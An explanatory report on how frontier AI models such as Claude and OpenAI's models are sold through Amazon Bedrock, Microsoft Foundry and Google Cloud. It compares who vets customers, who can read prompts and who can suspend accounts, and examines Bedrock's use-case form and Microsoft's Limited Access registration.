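# Frontier AI models sold through cloud platforms: customer vetting, monitoring and accountability

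## Buying a model directly and buying it through a cloud

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The companies that develop them are called model providers. A business usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API). Its software sends text, called the prompt, to a remote computer that runs the model and sends back an answer, called the output. The business pays according to how much text it sends and receives. If it has its account with the model provider and sends its prompts there, it is using the direct API.

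Many businesses have no such account and instead buy the same model on a cloud platform, where a cloud company sells access to models, including those made by other companies. The three large platforms are Amazon Bedrock, which belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS); Microsoft Foundry, which includes the Azure OpenAI service; and Google Cloud Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. This arrangement puts a second company between the model provider and the user. Someone still has to check who the customer is, run the model, look for misuse and close the account when misuse turns up, but which company does each task depends on the platform.

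Customers buy models through a cloud mostly for administrative reasons. When Microsoft announced that Claude was generally available on Foundry, it said corporate AI projects stall because of procurement, governance, networking and data rather than the quality of the models. Microsoft was promoting its own service, but the claim is plausible, because a large company has often already negotiated a contract with a cloud company and taken it through legal and security review, and would have to repeat that work for a new supplier. AWS advertises similar convenience to customers who get Claude through an existing AWS account, since staff keep their current credentials and usage appears on the same bill and in the same audit logs. The price is the same as buying from Anthropic directly. Some customers have also committed to spending a minimum amount with their cloud company, and according to Anthropic's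 *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, eligible customers can count Claude usage towards their commitment to Microsoft.

Data location is the other large reason to buy through a cloud. A bank or a hospital may have to keep its records within one country or bloc. Cloud platforms offer regional endpoints, which are network addresses that keep storage and processing inside a chosen region, and global endpoints, which send each request wherever there is spare capacity. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes both. On Bedrock, a regional endpoint costs 10 percent more than a global one, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

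### Signing up with Anthropic and with OpenAI

Suppose a Dutch insurer wants a model to summarise claims files and goes to Anthropic first. It opens an account and accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Because the insurer is in the European Economic Area, its contract is with Anthropic's Irish company. Anthropic may ask it to prepay by buying credits. The insurer may build Claude into a product for its own policyholders, but it may not resell access to Claude unless Anthropic expressly approves. It is responsible for all activity under its account.

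The contract also incorporates the Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do with Claude, and the Supported Regions Policy, which lists the countries Anthropic serves. The insurer must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its identity and its use of the service.

That last duty matters because Anthropic does not vet every customer before giving it access. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks "for a few use cases", which a customer may face when it tries to use certain capabilities or during routine platform integrity checks. An outside firm, Persona Identities, carries out the identity checks. If checked, the insurer would supply its legal name, address and business registration number, and the employee acting for it would photograph a passport or other government ID and perhaps take a live selfie. Persona keeps the images.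 Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example when someone appeals, but does not copy them to its own systems.

A customer can work for a long time before anyone checks who it is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* dates the start of identity screening to April 2026 and reports a wave of new prompts around 12 November, when an updated policy on location and ownership took effect. Access from an unsupported region can trigger a check, as can unauthorised resale. Some users who received prompts had been paying for a year or more. One described losing access after passing a review with a Chinese passport, while others with Chinese passports kept theirs. These accounts come from users' own posts, and Anthropic had released no totals, so they don't show how often checks happen or go wrong.

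Anthropic can suspend the insurer's access if it reasonably believes that the insurer or one of its users is violating the policies, and it promises only reasonable efforts to send written notice. Ending the contract for convenience takes 30 days' notice. The Usage Policy, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) quotes, also lets Anthropic slow an account down, block or alter the model's answers, or suspend or terminate access.

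OpenAI also sells its API to paying account holders under its own usage policies. It publishes a list of supported countries and territories, and anyone who uses the API elsewhere, or offers it to others there, risks having their account blocked or suspended. Like Anthropic, OpenAI checks identity selectively, but its checks serve more to control access to particular products. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require business verification, identity verification or both before a customer can use certain models or features. The insurer would give its registered name and address, along with a tax or registration number if asked, and describe its activities or its intended use of the service. OpenAI may check this information against official registers and screen the business for compliance risk.

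If the insurer fails verification, it keeps whatever access it already had. It may not learn why it failed, because OpenAI gives no further details about individual decisions. OpenAI also does not override results by hand. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one person to front for several.

### Anthropic's rule on ownership

Until September 2025, Anthropic's regional restrictions did not stop companies from China and other unsupported regions from using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This explicitly includes organisations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

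If a Shanghai group bought 60 percent of the Dutch insurer, then, the insurer would lose access to Claude even though its office, staff and policyholders had not moved. The announcement doesn't explain how to count ownership through a chain of companies. If the group instead bought 60 percent of a holding company that owned 60 percent of the insurer, its stake in the insurer would be 36 percent, but it would still hold a majority of the votes at each level. The broader test of control would seem to cover this case.

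Anthropic defends the rule by arguing that companies controlled by authoritarian states can be legally ordered to share data or work with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries abroad remain under this pressure. It also fears distillation, in which a rival model is trained on Claude's answers. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the decision the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. In July 2026, Anthropic still described itself as the only frontier AI company to refuse Chinese-controlled firms incorporated abroad. If that is right, the insurer with the Shanghai owner could still buy from OpenAI.

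### Amazon Bedrock

If the insurer, still Dutch-owned, buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, it can use its existing AWS account and doesn't need one with Anthropic. An administrator grants the permissions for subscribing to models and completes the form that AWS requires for Anthropic's models, which covers who the customer is and how it plans to use the model. Amazon sets access conditions separately for each Claude model, and several recent ones, including Claude Fable 5.1, are open to all Bedrock customers.

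The insurer's prompts then go to machines that Anthropic cannot access. Amazon keeps Anthropic out by using model deployment accounts. An AWS account is a walled-off set of computing resources with its own permissions. Every AWS region that offers Bedrock has one deployment account for each model provider, and the Bedrock team owns and operates all of them. AWS's *Data protection* explains that after Anthropic delivers a model, Amazon puts a complete copy of the software that runs and trains it into the deployment account. Because Anthropic cannot access that account, it cannot see Bedrock's logs or the prompts and outputs of Bedrock's customers.

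Anthropic describes Claude on Bedrock as having "zero operator access". The phrase usually means a hosting design that prevents the staff who run a service from reading customers' data. Anthropic explains it as meaning that its own personnel cannot reach the machines on which the model runs, which is a slightly different promise because Amazon operates those machines. As for Amazon's staff, AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* stated in spring 2026 that Bedrock had an automated mechanism for detecting abuse, stored neither inputs nor outputs, and gave no human access to either.

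Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* repeat that Anthropic cannot see into a customer's part of Bedrock, but they make an exception for Covered Models, Anthropic's term for Claude models capable enough to be subject to extra retention and access rules on every platform. Anthropic may keep and review what customers send to those models.

If an employee of the insurer used any other Claude model on Bedrock to write phishing emails, Anthropic would have no log in which to find them. Amazon's automated systems might detect them, or the insurer might if it kept its own records, which Anthropic recommends doing for at least 30 days.

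Anthropic keeps some control over how much Bedrock customers can use its models. A customer starts with a quota of 2 million input tokens a minute (a token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word) and can request up to 5 million without Anthropic's approval. But even the starting quota is well over a million words a minute, so the approval rule affects very large customers, and a small group of fraudsters would never reach the level where it applies.

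### Claude Platform on AWS

On 11 May 2026, AWS launched Claude Platform on AWS, a second way to get Claude through Amazon (AWS, 2026). Anthropic, rather than AWS, operates this service, and customer data goes outside AWS's security boundary. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* bases the choice between the two products on who runs the service and which features it offers. Bedrock suits customers who want their data to stay with Amazon, while Claude Platform on AWS suits those who want every feature of Anthropic's own platform from the first day.

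To sign up, the insurer starts in its AWS account and accepts Anthropic's licence along with Amazon's terms. Amazon then sends it to an Anthropic page, where it enters the organisation's name, type, country and intended use. Completing that form creates an Anthropic organisation and commits the insurer to the same Commercial Terms and Usage Policy that a direct customer accepts. The insurer therefore has one bill but also a contract with Anthropic, so AWS's promise that there are no separate vendor contracts to manage is only partly true.

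From then on, AWS checks the insurer's credentials and passes each request to Anthropic with a token that identifies the sender. Anthropic runs the model, sets usage limits and is the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. Amazon processes the billing and identity information. Each answer carries two reference numbers, one for tracing the request at AWS and one at Anthropic.

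The location of the hardware has changed since the launch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the company now uses AWS infrastructure to run the model and store the content of workspaces (the units into which customers divide their projects), and only workspaces created before 18 September 2026 may still involve processing elsewhere. Anthropic still operates the service and can control prompts held on Amazon's hardware, so the fact that the model runs on AWS does not reliably show who can read them.

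The drawback of Claude Platform on AWS for the Dutch insurer is that customers can't restrict processing to the European Union. They can choose only the United States or anywhere in the world. Bedrock does let customers keep processing inside the EU, so European firms with strict rules on data location will tend to use it, even though it is where Anthropic has the least visibility into customers' use. Anthropic itself recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be the sole data processor.

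### Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud

On Microsoft Foundry, who operates the service depends on whose model the customer buys. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models as its own Azure service, with its own content filtering and abuse monitoring. It describes them as the same models that OpenAI sells, and in late 2025 it required no registration form for most of them. For Claude, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two hosting options, one on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure and one on Anthropic's, and Anthropic operates the service in both. The Azure option covers some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, while the more capable Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

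Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Microsoft's documentation also identifies Anthropic as the seller, with the charges appearing on the customer's Azure bill. When first deploying a Claude model, the insurer would accept the marketplace terms and choose its industry from a list. Anthropic's description of the process includes no other questions about the customer.

The Azure option changes where data is stored more than it changes who handles it. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic remained the independent data processor under both options, and that content flagged by automatic safeguards could leave Azure for review by Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's November documentation, however, flagged content stays in Azure storage, while records without prompts or answers, such as safety scores, identifiers and billing data, go to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic still reviews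 the flagged content. Foundry had no European data zone for Claude in July and still offered only global and US deployments in November. InfoQ quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason.

Google Cloud's arrangement resembles Bedrock's. Anthropic's Service Specific Terms list Bedrock and Vertex AI, the old name for Google's platform, as the two platforms where the cloud company hosts and manages Claude. The list doesn't include Foundry, which is consistent with Anthropic running Claude on that platform. As on Bedrock, Anthropic has no access to customers' prompts or outputs on Google's platform unless the customers use a Covered Model.

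Anthropic still had a contract with customers when a cloud platform hosted its models. It wrote commercial terms for customers on Vertex in March 2024 (Anthropic, 2024) and had a separate set for customers on Bedrock by September of that year (Anthropic, 2024). A firm could therefore have a contract with a model provider that had never checked the firm's identity and could not see its prompts.

### Whether the clouds apply the ownership rule

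Such contracts let Anthropic apply its ownership rule to customers who buy Claude elsewhere. The Decoder reported in September 2025 that the ban covered customers who use Claude through cloud services as well as direct customers. Enforcing the rule is harder, because a request to summarise a claims file, for example, doesn't reveal who owns the company that sent it. Someone has to ask or look it up, and the company that opened the account is best placed to do so.

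There is little public sign that the cloud companies check who owns their customers. In the published sign-up steps, customers give their industry for Claude on Foundry, and their country and type of entity for Claude Platform on AWS. Neither set of steps includes a question about owners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google may screen for ownership without disclosing it.

If cloud platforms do screen customers, the screening has failed at least once. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were still getting access to Claude, according to *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they used through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries to buy access through Microsoft's Azure, a practice that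 the 2025 rule was meant to end. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) also lists overseas entities and cloud services among the workarounds. Anthropic replied that it was working with its partners to identify and ban accounts that break its policies, but did not describe what each partner does.

This is harder for Anthropic to explain on Azure than it would be on Bedrock, where it could say that it sees nothing. Anthropic operates the model on Azure's Foundry service, but it probably still missed these customers because Microsoft held the accounts and knew the names on them. So the rule covers cloud customers, but nobody outside the companies can tell how consistently it is applied to them.

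The table compares the routes. For customers under Anthropic's Commercial Terms, the last column is based on the company's published suspension clause. For the other routes, it is inferred from who holds the account and who runs the machines.

| Route | Who contracts with the customer | Who vets | Who runs the model | Who can read prompts | Who can suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, direct API | Anthropic | Anthropic, through Persona, in selected cases | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
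| OpenAI, direct API | OpenAI | OpenAI, in selected cases | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon for the account; Anthropic for use of the model | Amazon, with a use-case form for Claude | Amazon | Amazon's automated systems; Anthropic only for Covered Models | Amazon |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic for the service; Amazon for the account and billing | Amazon for the account; Anthropic at sign-up | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Amazon |
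| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic as seller; Microsoft for the account and billing | Microsoft for the account; a question about industry | Anthropic | Anthropic, including review of flagged content | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, under its abuse monitoring | Microsoft |
| Claude on Google Cloud Agent Platform | Google for the account; Anthropic for use of the model | Google for the account | Google | Google as host; Anthropic only for Covered Models | Google |

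### What monitoring needs

Being able to read prompts matters for safety only if a person or an automated system reviews them. Companies review prompts in several ways, some of which require storing more data than others.

A real-time classifier is a smaller AI system that checks each request or answer as it happens and can block it. It doesn't need records of earlier requests, so the company can delete everything after each check. However, it is poor at recognising a harmful project that someone has split into harmless pieces. A system administrator might ordinarily ask for a program that lists the machines on a network, a way to sort those machines by the age of their software, or a draft email telling staff to log in again. If all three requests come from one account in an afternoon, followed by an attempt to log in as those staff members, they look like preparation for a break-in.

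Abuse detection is the search for that kind of pattern, often after the fact and across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company keeps data from its most capable models because some forms of misuse become visible only across many requests, so the safeguards have to work over a stored window of use. Human review, in which a person reads the prompts and outputs, usually after an automated flag, also needs storage because the text must still exist when the reviewer opens the case.

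Under zero data retention, a company does not store prompts and outputs after answering a request. Businesses ask for it to protect confidential material, and Anthropic offers it on request on both Claude Platform on AWS and the direct API. Real-time classifiers still run. Even when Anthropic temporarily grants zero data retention for Covered Models, the classifiers and the Usage Policy still apply to all traffic. However, zero data retention removes the text that a human reviewer would read and most of the data that a search across requests would cover.

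Most monitoring can continue after a company deletes the prompts, because it can keep data derived from them. With Foundry's Azure option, Anthropic holds safety scores and identifiers on its own systems, separate from the text. An account that collects hundreds of high scores in a week would stand out in such records. Bedrock may work similarly, since AWS described it in spring 2026 as having automated abuse detection but no stored prompts, though that description did not explain the mechanism. Scores can show that an account deserves a closer look, but without the prompts a reviewer has no text with which to tell a criminal from a security team testing its own network.

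## Amazon Bedrock's use-case form for Claude

Amazon requires organisations that start using Claude on Bedrock to describe how they plan to use it. AWS calls the questionnaire the First Time Use form and requires it only for Anthropic's models. A reviewer who has safety scores but no prompts could still learn something from these descriptions.

### Before and after October 2025

In 2024, Bedrock customers had to request access to models in the AWS console, the website where they manage their accounts. Requesting Claude took more steps than requesting other models. That spring, AWS told customers to submit details of their use case, wait for the form's button to turn grey, select Anthropic and save their changes.

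Around March 2024, a user commented under AWS's help page *How do I enable access to Anthropic Claude models on Amazon Bedrock?* that they were still waiting for access two weeks after submitting the form. The user wanted Bedrock to answer questions from a stored set of documents, a feature that reportedly worked only with Claude at the time, so they couldn't try another model. AWS replied that it would review the help page. Another commenter said that access didn't start until the customer saved the changes, so the user may have missed that step rather than been waiting for someone to read the form. These few comments don't show how long customers usually waited.

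On 15 October 2025, Amazon enabled all of Bedrock's serverless models, which run on machines that AWS manages, by default in its commercial regions. Customers no longer had to activate models by hand, but they still had to submit a one-time form before first using an Anthropic model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). Amazon also retired the old request page. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* presents the change as making Bedrock consistent with other AWS services, where customers control access through ordinary AWS permissions.

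Amazon runs the form, but the requirement comes from Anthropic, according to AWS's *Request access to models*, which doesn't explain its purpose.

### Filling in the form

The form has six fields. The Dutch insurer from the previous section might complete them like this:

| Field | What it accepts | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | Up to 128 characters | Its trading name |
| Company website | Up to 128 characters | Its home page |
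| Intended users | Internal, external or both | Internal |
| Industry | Up to 128 characters | Insurance |
| Other industry | Up to 128 characters | Nothing to add |
| Use cases | Up to 8,192 characters | Summarising claims files for staff |

The form's last field has room for more than a thousand words, but customers have reasons to write much less. In June 2025, US Census Bureau staff copied the questions into their technical notes, *Amazon Bedrock*, which include an instruction to leave personal information and intellectual property out of the description. That is sensible for protecting secrets, but it also encourages vague answers. The bureau listed its industry as government and its intended users as internal employees.

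An individual developer or student without a company website can enter a personal portfolio or a profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The form has no field for a country, a company registration number, an owner or a person responsible for the account. OpenAI's business verification covers some of these details, as does the sign-up page for Claude Platform on AWS, according to AWS. Microsoft has used its own registration forms for some OpenAI models.

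An employee picks a Claude model from the catalogue in the console, then fills in and submits the form. This requires an AWS permission called PutUseCaseForModelAccess, which an administrator can give to anyone in the company. Anthropic's terms, published in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, require whoever accepts them for a company to have the legal authority to bind it. A junior developer could easily have the permission without that authority. AWS treats the first request to the model as acceptance of the terms, so the customer doesn't sign anything.

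Software can also submit the form. AWS publishes sample code with blanks for the six answers, so a company with many separate accounts could use a short script to send the same answers from each. According to AWS's *PutUseCaseForModelAccess*, Bedrock responds to a successful submission with a success code and an empty message. The errors listed there cover missing permissions, too many requests, server faults and invalid input, but not an objection by Amazon or Anthropic to the use.

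### Immediate access

AWS grants access immediately after a customer successfully submits the form. Anthropic tells customers the same in its instructions for running Claude Code, its programming tool, through Bedrock.

A customer may still have to wait, because the first request to a model starts a background subscription process that can take up to 15 minutes, though requests may succeed in the meantime. Bedrock returns an error if the customer hasn't submitted the form. Classmethod's *Bedrock で Anthropic にユースケースを送信する方法を教えてください* (2025), a guide by a Japanese cloud consultancy, reproduces the error message, which includes advice to try again in 15 minutes if the customer has already submitted the form. The guide also notes that the console showed no confirmation after a successful submission.

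Customers get access so quickly that it is very unlikely a person reads each description first. Software could screen the text within seconds and reject a plan to write malware, for example, but neither company describes such a check. The only check users have encountered concerns format. A developer's troubleshooting guide, *AWS Bedrock + Anthropic Claude* (2026), traces a failed submission to a web address without "www.", and adding it solved the problem. A human reviewer would not have rejected a customer for that, so the check was probably automated.

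AWS describes something closer to a decision in GovCloud, the separate regions it runs for US government work. Customers there still use a model access page, and AWS says it notifies them whether it has granted or denied access based on their answers. It doesn't specify which answers lead to a refusal or who decides. This wording might be left over from the older process, since the surrounding steps closely resemble those all customers followed before October 2025.

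### Who receives the answers

Amazon receives the answers and keeps them. A second Bedrock command, described in AWS's *GetUseCaseForModelAccess*, returns the submitted form to the customer, which requires a stored copy.

It is less clear whether Anthropic gets a copy. It would be odd for Anthropic to require a form it never sees, though it might have left the matter to Amazon. AWS's Service Terms, which ConductAtlas (2026) quotes, allow Amazon to give a model provider information about a customer's use of its model, as long as this excludes the customer's content. That clause could cover the answers on the form, but it doesn't mention them.

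Amazon has passed on some information about customers. Under its September 2024 terms for Bedrock, Anthropic received usage data from AWS to check compliance with its rules. This included, for example, notifications of how much a customer used the service and of harmful content the customer had submitted, but not the content itself. The equivalent clause in the August 2025 version no longer mentions these notifications, and it is unclear whether Amazon still sends them. In June 2026, AWS added that it may tell Anthropic when requests carry a marker from products such as Claude Code.

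In their instructions for the form, the two companies also don't mention anyone reading the answers later. Someone might look them up during an investigation, or sales staff might use them to find promising customers, but there is no public evidence of either.

### Using the answers after a warning

The form is most useful once something has gone wrong. Suppose Amazon's automated systems flag the insurer's account because many of its requests resemble phishing emails. The insurer mentioned only claims files in its description, which would not explain those requests, so an investigator would have good reason to contact the company. The same warnings would be less surprising from a security firm that had declared it writes fake phishing emails to train its clients' staff.

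A criminal can describe a training business on the form as easily as an honest firm can. The form has no field for evidence, such as a client contract, and AWS doesn't describe later checking the declared purpose against actual use. Such a check would be hard to do well for most Claude models on Bedrock without stored prompts.

The form doesn't establish identity either. Anyone could type in the Census Bureau's name and web address, and AWS doesn't describe a check that the person submitting the form works for the organisation or controls its website. Amazon knows more about a customer from the AWS account, which has a billing address and a means of payment. Those details would be more useful than the form to an investigator trying to identify who was behind an account, although criminals also open accounts with false details or steal real customers' accounts.

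The answers on the form could still help with enforcement. Bedrock customers, like direct customers, must cooperate when Anthropic checks their identity and use, and a declared purpose gives Anthropic something specific to ask about. Anthropic's right to suspend access depends on what the customer does with Claude, so a false answer would mainly be evidence that the misuse was deliberate. The 2024 Bedrock terms were more specific about how suspension worked, giving Anthropic the right to require AWS to suspend a customer. Amazon would presumably still have to carry out the suspension.

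### The newer endpoint, which needs no form

A customer can avoid the form by sending its requests to a different network address, or endpoint. Bedrock's older endpoint is bedrock-runtime. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* dates a newer one, bedrock-mantle, to 3 December 2025. Amazon built bedrock-mantle to accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, and it also accepts Anthropic's format, so developers can move existing software to Bedrock with few changes. AWS's access instructions state that the form isn't necessary for Anthropic models on bedrock-mantle.

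For part of 2026, Amazon steered new customers towards this endpoint. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches a redesigned console optimized for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026) announced the launch on 4 June of a new console designed around bedrock-mantle. That month, AWS's *Inference using Anthropic Messages API* also recommended bedrock-mantle for new applications. A company that followed this advice could have put Claude into a product without declaring a purpose. On 15 August, AWS changed its recommendation to bedrock-runtime, where the form applies. The entry recording the change gives no reason and doesn't mention the form. AWS still fully supports bedrock-mantle, and existing applications can stay on it.

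The exemption doesn't cover Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic, they run only on bedrock-runtime, so customers need the form for them. Older Mythos models are available on bedrock-mantle, but only to customers who have passed a separate verification. Many other models have no such restriction. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, runs on both endpoints and is open to all Bedrock customers.

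So the insurer must describe its business to use Opus 4.8 at one address but not at the other. Amazon and Anthropic probably don't rely on the form to keep dangerous customers away from Claude. If they did, this would be a serious gap, because a criminal could choose the second address. The form is probably closer to a customer record left over from the older request process. The exemption also makes the records less useful to an investigator. A missing form isn't suspicious in itself, because the account may have used bedrock-mantle.

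### Payment, location and new accounts

Some other conditions for using Claude on Bedrock are harder to get around. Anthropic sells its Bedrock models through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for other companies' products, whereas models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral don't go through it. Someone in the customer's account therefore needs permission to subscribe to Marketplace products, and the account needs a valid payment method for Marketplace purchases. Once that person has enabled a Claude model, colleagues can use it without that permission.

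According to AWS's help page on Claude, a customer's AWS account and billing address must be in a country or territory that Anthropic supports, and Bedrock can reject requests from elsewhere. This is a stronger test than a question on the form would be, because Amazon already uses the billing address to charge the customer. But it wouldn't stop a Chinese-owned company with a Dutch address.

Amazon also appears to hold back some new accounts. In *Anthropic FTU form blocked despite verified IAM, Marketplace, Billing, and Bedrock service*, a post on AWS's user forum, a customer reported getting an error when submitting the form that said the account was not authorised. The customer had the right permissions, a valid Visa card and no overdue bills, and AWS's technical support hadn't replied after two days. The customer later reported that the form was blocked because the account was new and Amazon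 needed to see more activity on it. Amazon's sales chat then arranged a meeting with a sales representative and a developer to sort out the problem.

That report comes from one user, and AWS didn't confirm it in the thread, though other users on the forum describe similar blocks on new accounts. If it is accurate, Amazon had a person talk to this customer before granting access because of the account's short history, rather than the customer's stated plans. The form doesn't require such a conversation. A rule like this makes sense against fraud, since criminals can open new accounts in bulk, but it also delays honest start-ups, and someone who has taken over an account with a long billing record would probably pass.

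### What the customer's own administrators can block

Before October 2025, nobody in a company could use a model until someone had enabled it. Since then, new models have been enabled by default, and an administrator has to block the ones the company doesn't want its staff to use.

AWS gives administrators two main tools: Identity and Access Management (IAM) policies, which control what particular people or programs can do within one AWS account, and service control policies, which set limits across many accounts. The insurer could use an IAM policy to let its claims team use only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a service control policy to block every DeepSeek model across the company. AWS recommends listing the permitted models and denying the rest, because a list of forbidden models goes out of date whenever a new one appears.

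The reliable way for an administrator to stop people using Claude is to deny their requests to the model. AWS warns that removing permission to subscribe doesn't block the first request, because Bedrock starts the subscription automatically. Cancelling an existing agreement with Anthropic works only until the next request, which creates a new one. A company whose lawyers want to read Anthropic's terms first has to block requests until they have done so, because the first request counts as acceptance.

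The permission to send a request to a model has a different name on the newer endpoint, bedrock-mantle, than on bedrock-runtime. AWS's published examples of blocking rules cover only the older name. If employees have permission to use both endpoints, an administrator who copies those examples would block Claude on bedrock-runtime but leave it available on bedrock-mantle.

Administrators can use service control policies to choose models and, as InfoQ (2026) reported in June, to control a data-sharing setting that some Claude models require.

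### One form for a whole corporate group

Large companies usually have many AWS accounts, often one for each subsidiary or project. AWS lets them join these into an organisation, with one management account and the rest as member accounts. If the company submits the form for Claude from the management account, the submission also covers every member account. The company has to submit it again only for opt-in regions, the AWS regions that customers must switch on themselves.

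Suppose the Dutch insurer belongs to a financial group whose parent company submits the form from the management account. The parent enters its own name and website, lists its industry as insurance, and states that employees will use Claude to summarise claims files. The group also owns a debt-collection business with its own member account. Its developers use Claude to build a chatbot that negotiates repayments with members of the public on behalf of outside clients.

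The subsidiary is in a different industry, and its chatbot serves external users for a purpose the parent never mentioned. The subsidiary's first request to Claude still works, provided the usual permissions and payment method are in place, because its account inherits the parent's form. AWS's published steps don't require the subsidiary to submit its own form or the parent to update the old one. If debtors later complained that the chatbot was threatening them, an investigator who looked up the declared purpose would find the parent's description of insurance paperwork.

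Amazon could still hold the parent responsible for the whole of any liability for what happened, because AWS's Service Terms make a management account with all organisation features switched on jointly and severally liable for the actions of its member accounts. The terms limit membership mainly to accounts used by the company, its affiliates, its employees and subcontractors currently working for it, so an outside software firm working as a subcontractor could also inherit the form.

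The parent can prevent this by using a service control policy to block Claude in the debt collector's account until its lawyers have reviewed the chatbot. It has good reason to, since it shares the liability and can find out what its subsidiary is building. Amazon could also refuse or suspend the account, but nothing in the form process would prompt it to ask about the chatbot before the first debtor used it.

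## Microsoft's registration forms for OpenAI models

Amazon gives customers access to Claude as soon as they submit a form, but in 2023 and for much of 2024, companies that wanted to use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud had to wait for Microsoft to approve them. Microsoft has since opened most of these models to every Azure customer. Its remaining reviews are mostly of customers who ask for less filtering or monitoring.

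### Approval before first use

Microsoft labels a service Limited Access if customers must register and meet Microsoft's criteria before using it. The label also covers face identification, speaker recognition and synthetic voices, which could help someone track or impersonate a person. Microsoft told existing customers of Limited Access services that they would lose access unless they were approved by 30 June 2023.

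Microsoft's July 2024 rules, set out in *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, restricted OpenAI's models to approved enterprise customers and partners. Applicants selected the models they wanted on a form, which then listed purposes for those models. They had to declare every purpose they intended and could use the service only for those purposes. Adding one later required another form. Microsoft vetted applicants and approved or refused access at its sole discretion, and it could ask customers to verify their answers again.

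Under these rules, the Dutch insurer could have registered to summarise claims files, but it would have had to update Microsoft before building a chatbot for policyholders. Amazon doesn't require such an update. Microsoft's fixed list of purposes also left less room for vague answers than the large text box on Amazon's form. Neither company described any routine check of declared purposes against actual use.

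### The end of general registration

Microsoft dropped the general registration requirement between July and November 2024. By 3 November, under its *Limited access for Azure OpenAI Service*, all Azure customers were eligible unless Microsoft indicated otherwise in the service. They needed a form only to change the content filters or the abuse monitoring. Microsoft also stopped limiting customers to purposes they had declared in advance and permitted any use consistent with its product terms and code of conduct.

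Microsoft's general questions-and-answers page on Limited Access contradicted this as late as July 2025, when it still listed all of Azure OpenAI among the services that need registration. The page was probably out of date, since it also still listed June 2023 as the deadline for customers to register.

Microsoft kept registration for some individual models, usually new ones. The table gives the main cases since the general requirement ended.

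| Model | Date | Access on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Registration; customers approved for the earlier o1-preview joined the waiting list automatically |
| computer-use-preview | March 2025 | Registration, even for customers approved for other restricted models |
| GPT-image-1 | April 2025 | Registration |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Registration; none for the mini, nano and chat versions |
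| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | Registration; approval for GPT-5 carried over |
| GPT-image-1.5 | December 2025 | Registration |
| GPT-5.6 series | July 2026 | Generally available |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Limited Access customers only; open to all by 14 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | Generally available at launch |

The entries up to 2025 come mainly from Microsoft's record of Azure OpenAI releases. Customers often had to pass only one review. For example, anyone with access to OpenAI's o3 model could use GPT-5 without a further request, according to *What's new in Azure AI Foundry* (Brady, 2025). This suggests that Microsoft mostly assessed customers rather than their plans for each model.

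By May 2026, the only OpenAI model that Microsoft's model list marked as needing registration was computer-use-preview, an experimental model from March 2025 that controls a mouse and keyboard by reading screenshots. The same list includes computer use among the abilities of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 without marking either as needing registration, so the restriction makes less sense than it did when few models could do this. Some customers had to request capacity before they could deploy GPT-5.5, while those in Microsoft's usage tiers 5 and 6 had capacity by default. A capacity request can delay a customer, but Microsoft presents it as a matter of quota rather than a check on the customer's plans.

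Microsoft made the GPT-5.6 series generally available in July without a restricted phase. But it initially released GPT-6 Astra only through its Foundry Limited Access Program, on 3 September 2026, before opening the model to all Foundry customers on 14 September (Microsoft, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026, revised 14 September). It made the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, generally available at launch (Microsoft, 2026). Apart from OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models, computer-use-preview therefore appears to be the only OpenAI model on Azure that still needed registration in late 2026.

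Microsoft's rules of June 2026 still allow it to designate any model that it sells itself, or a particular version of one, as Limited Access and to set the criteria for using it.

### Turning down the filters or the monitoring

Microsoft developed and runs two safeguards around OpenAI's models, content filters and abuse monitoring. The filters, which Microsoft now calls guardrails, block harmful material above a set level of severity in real time. A customer who wants to change both safeguards has to submit two forms.

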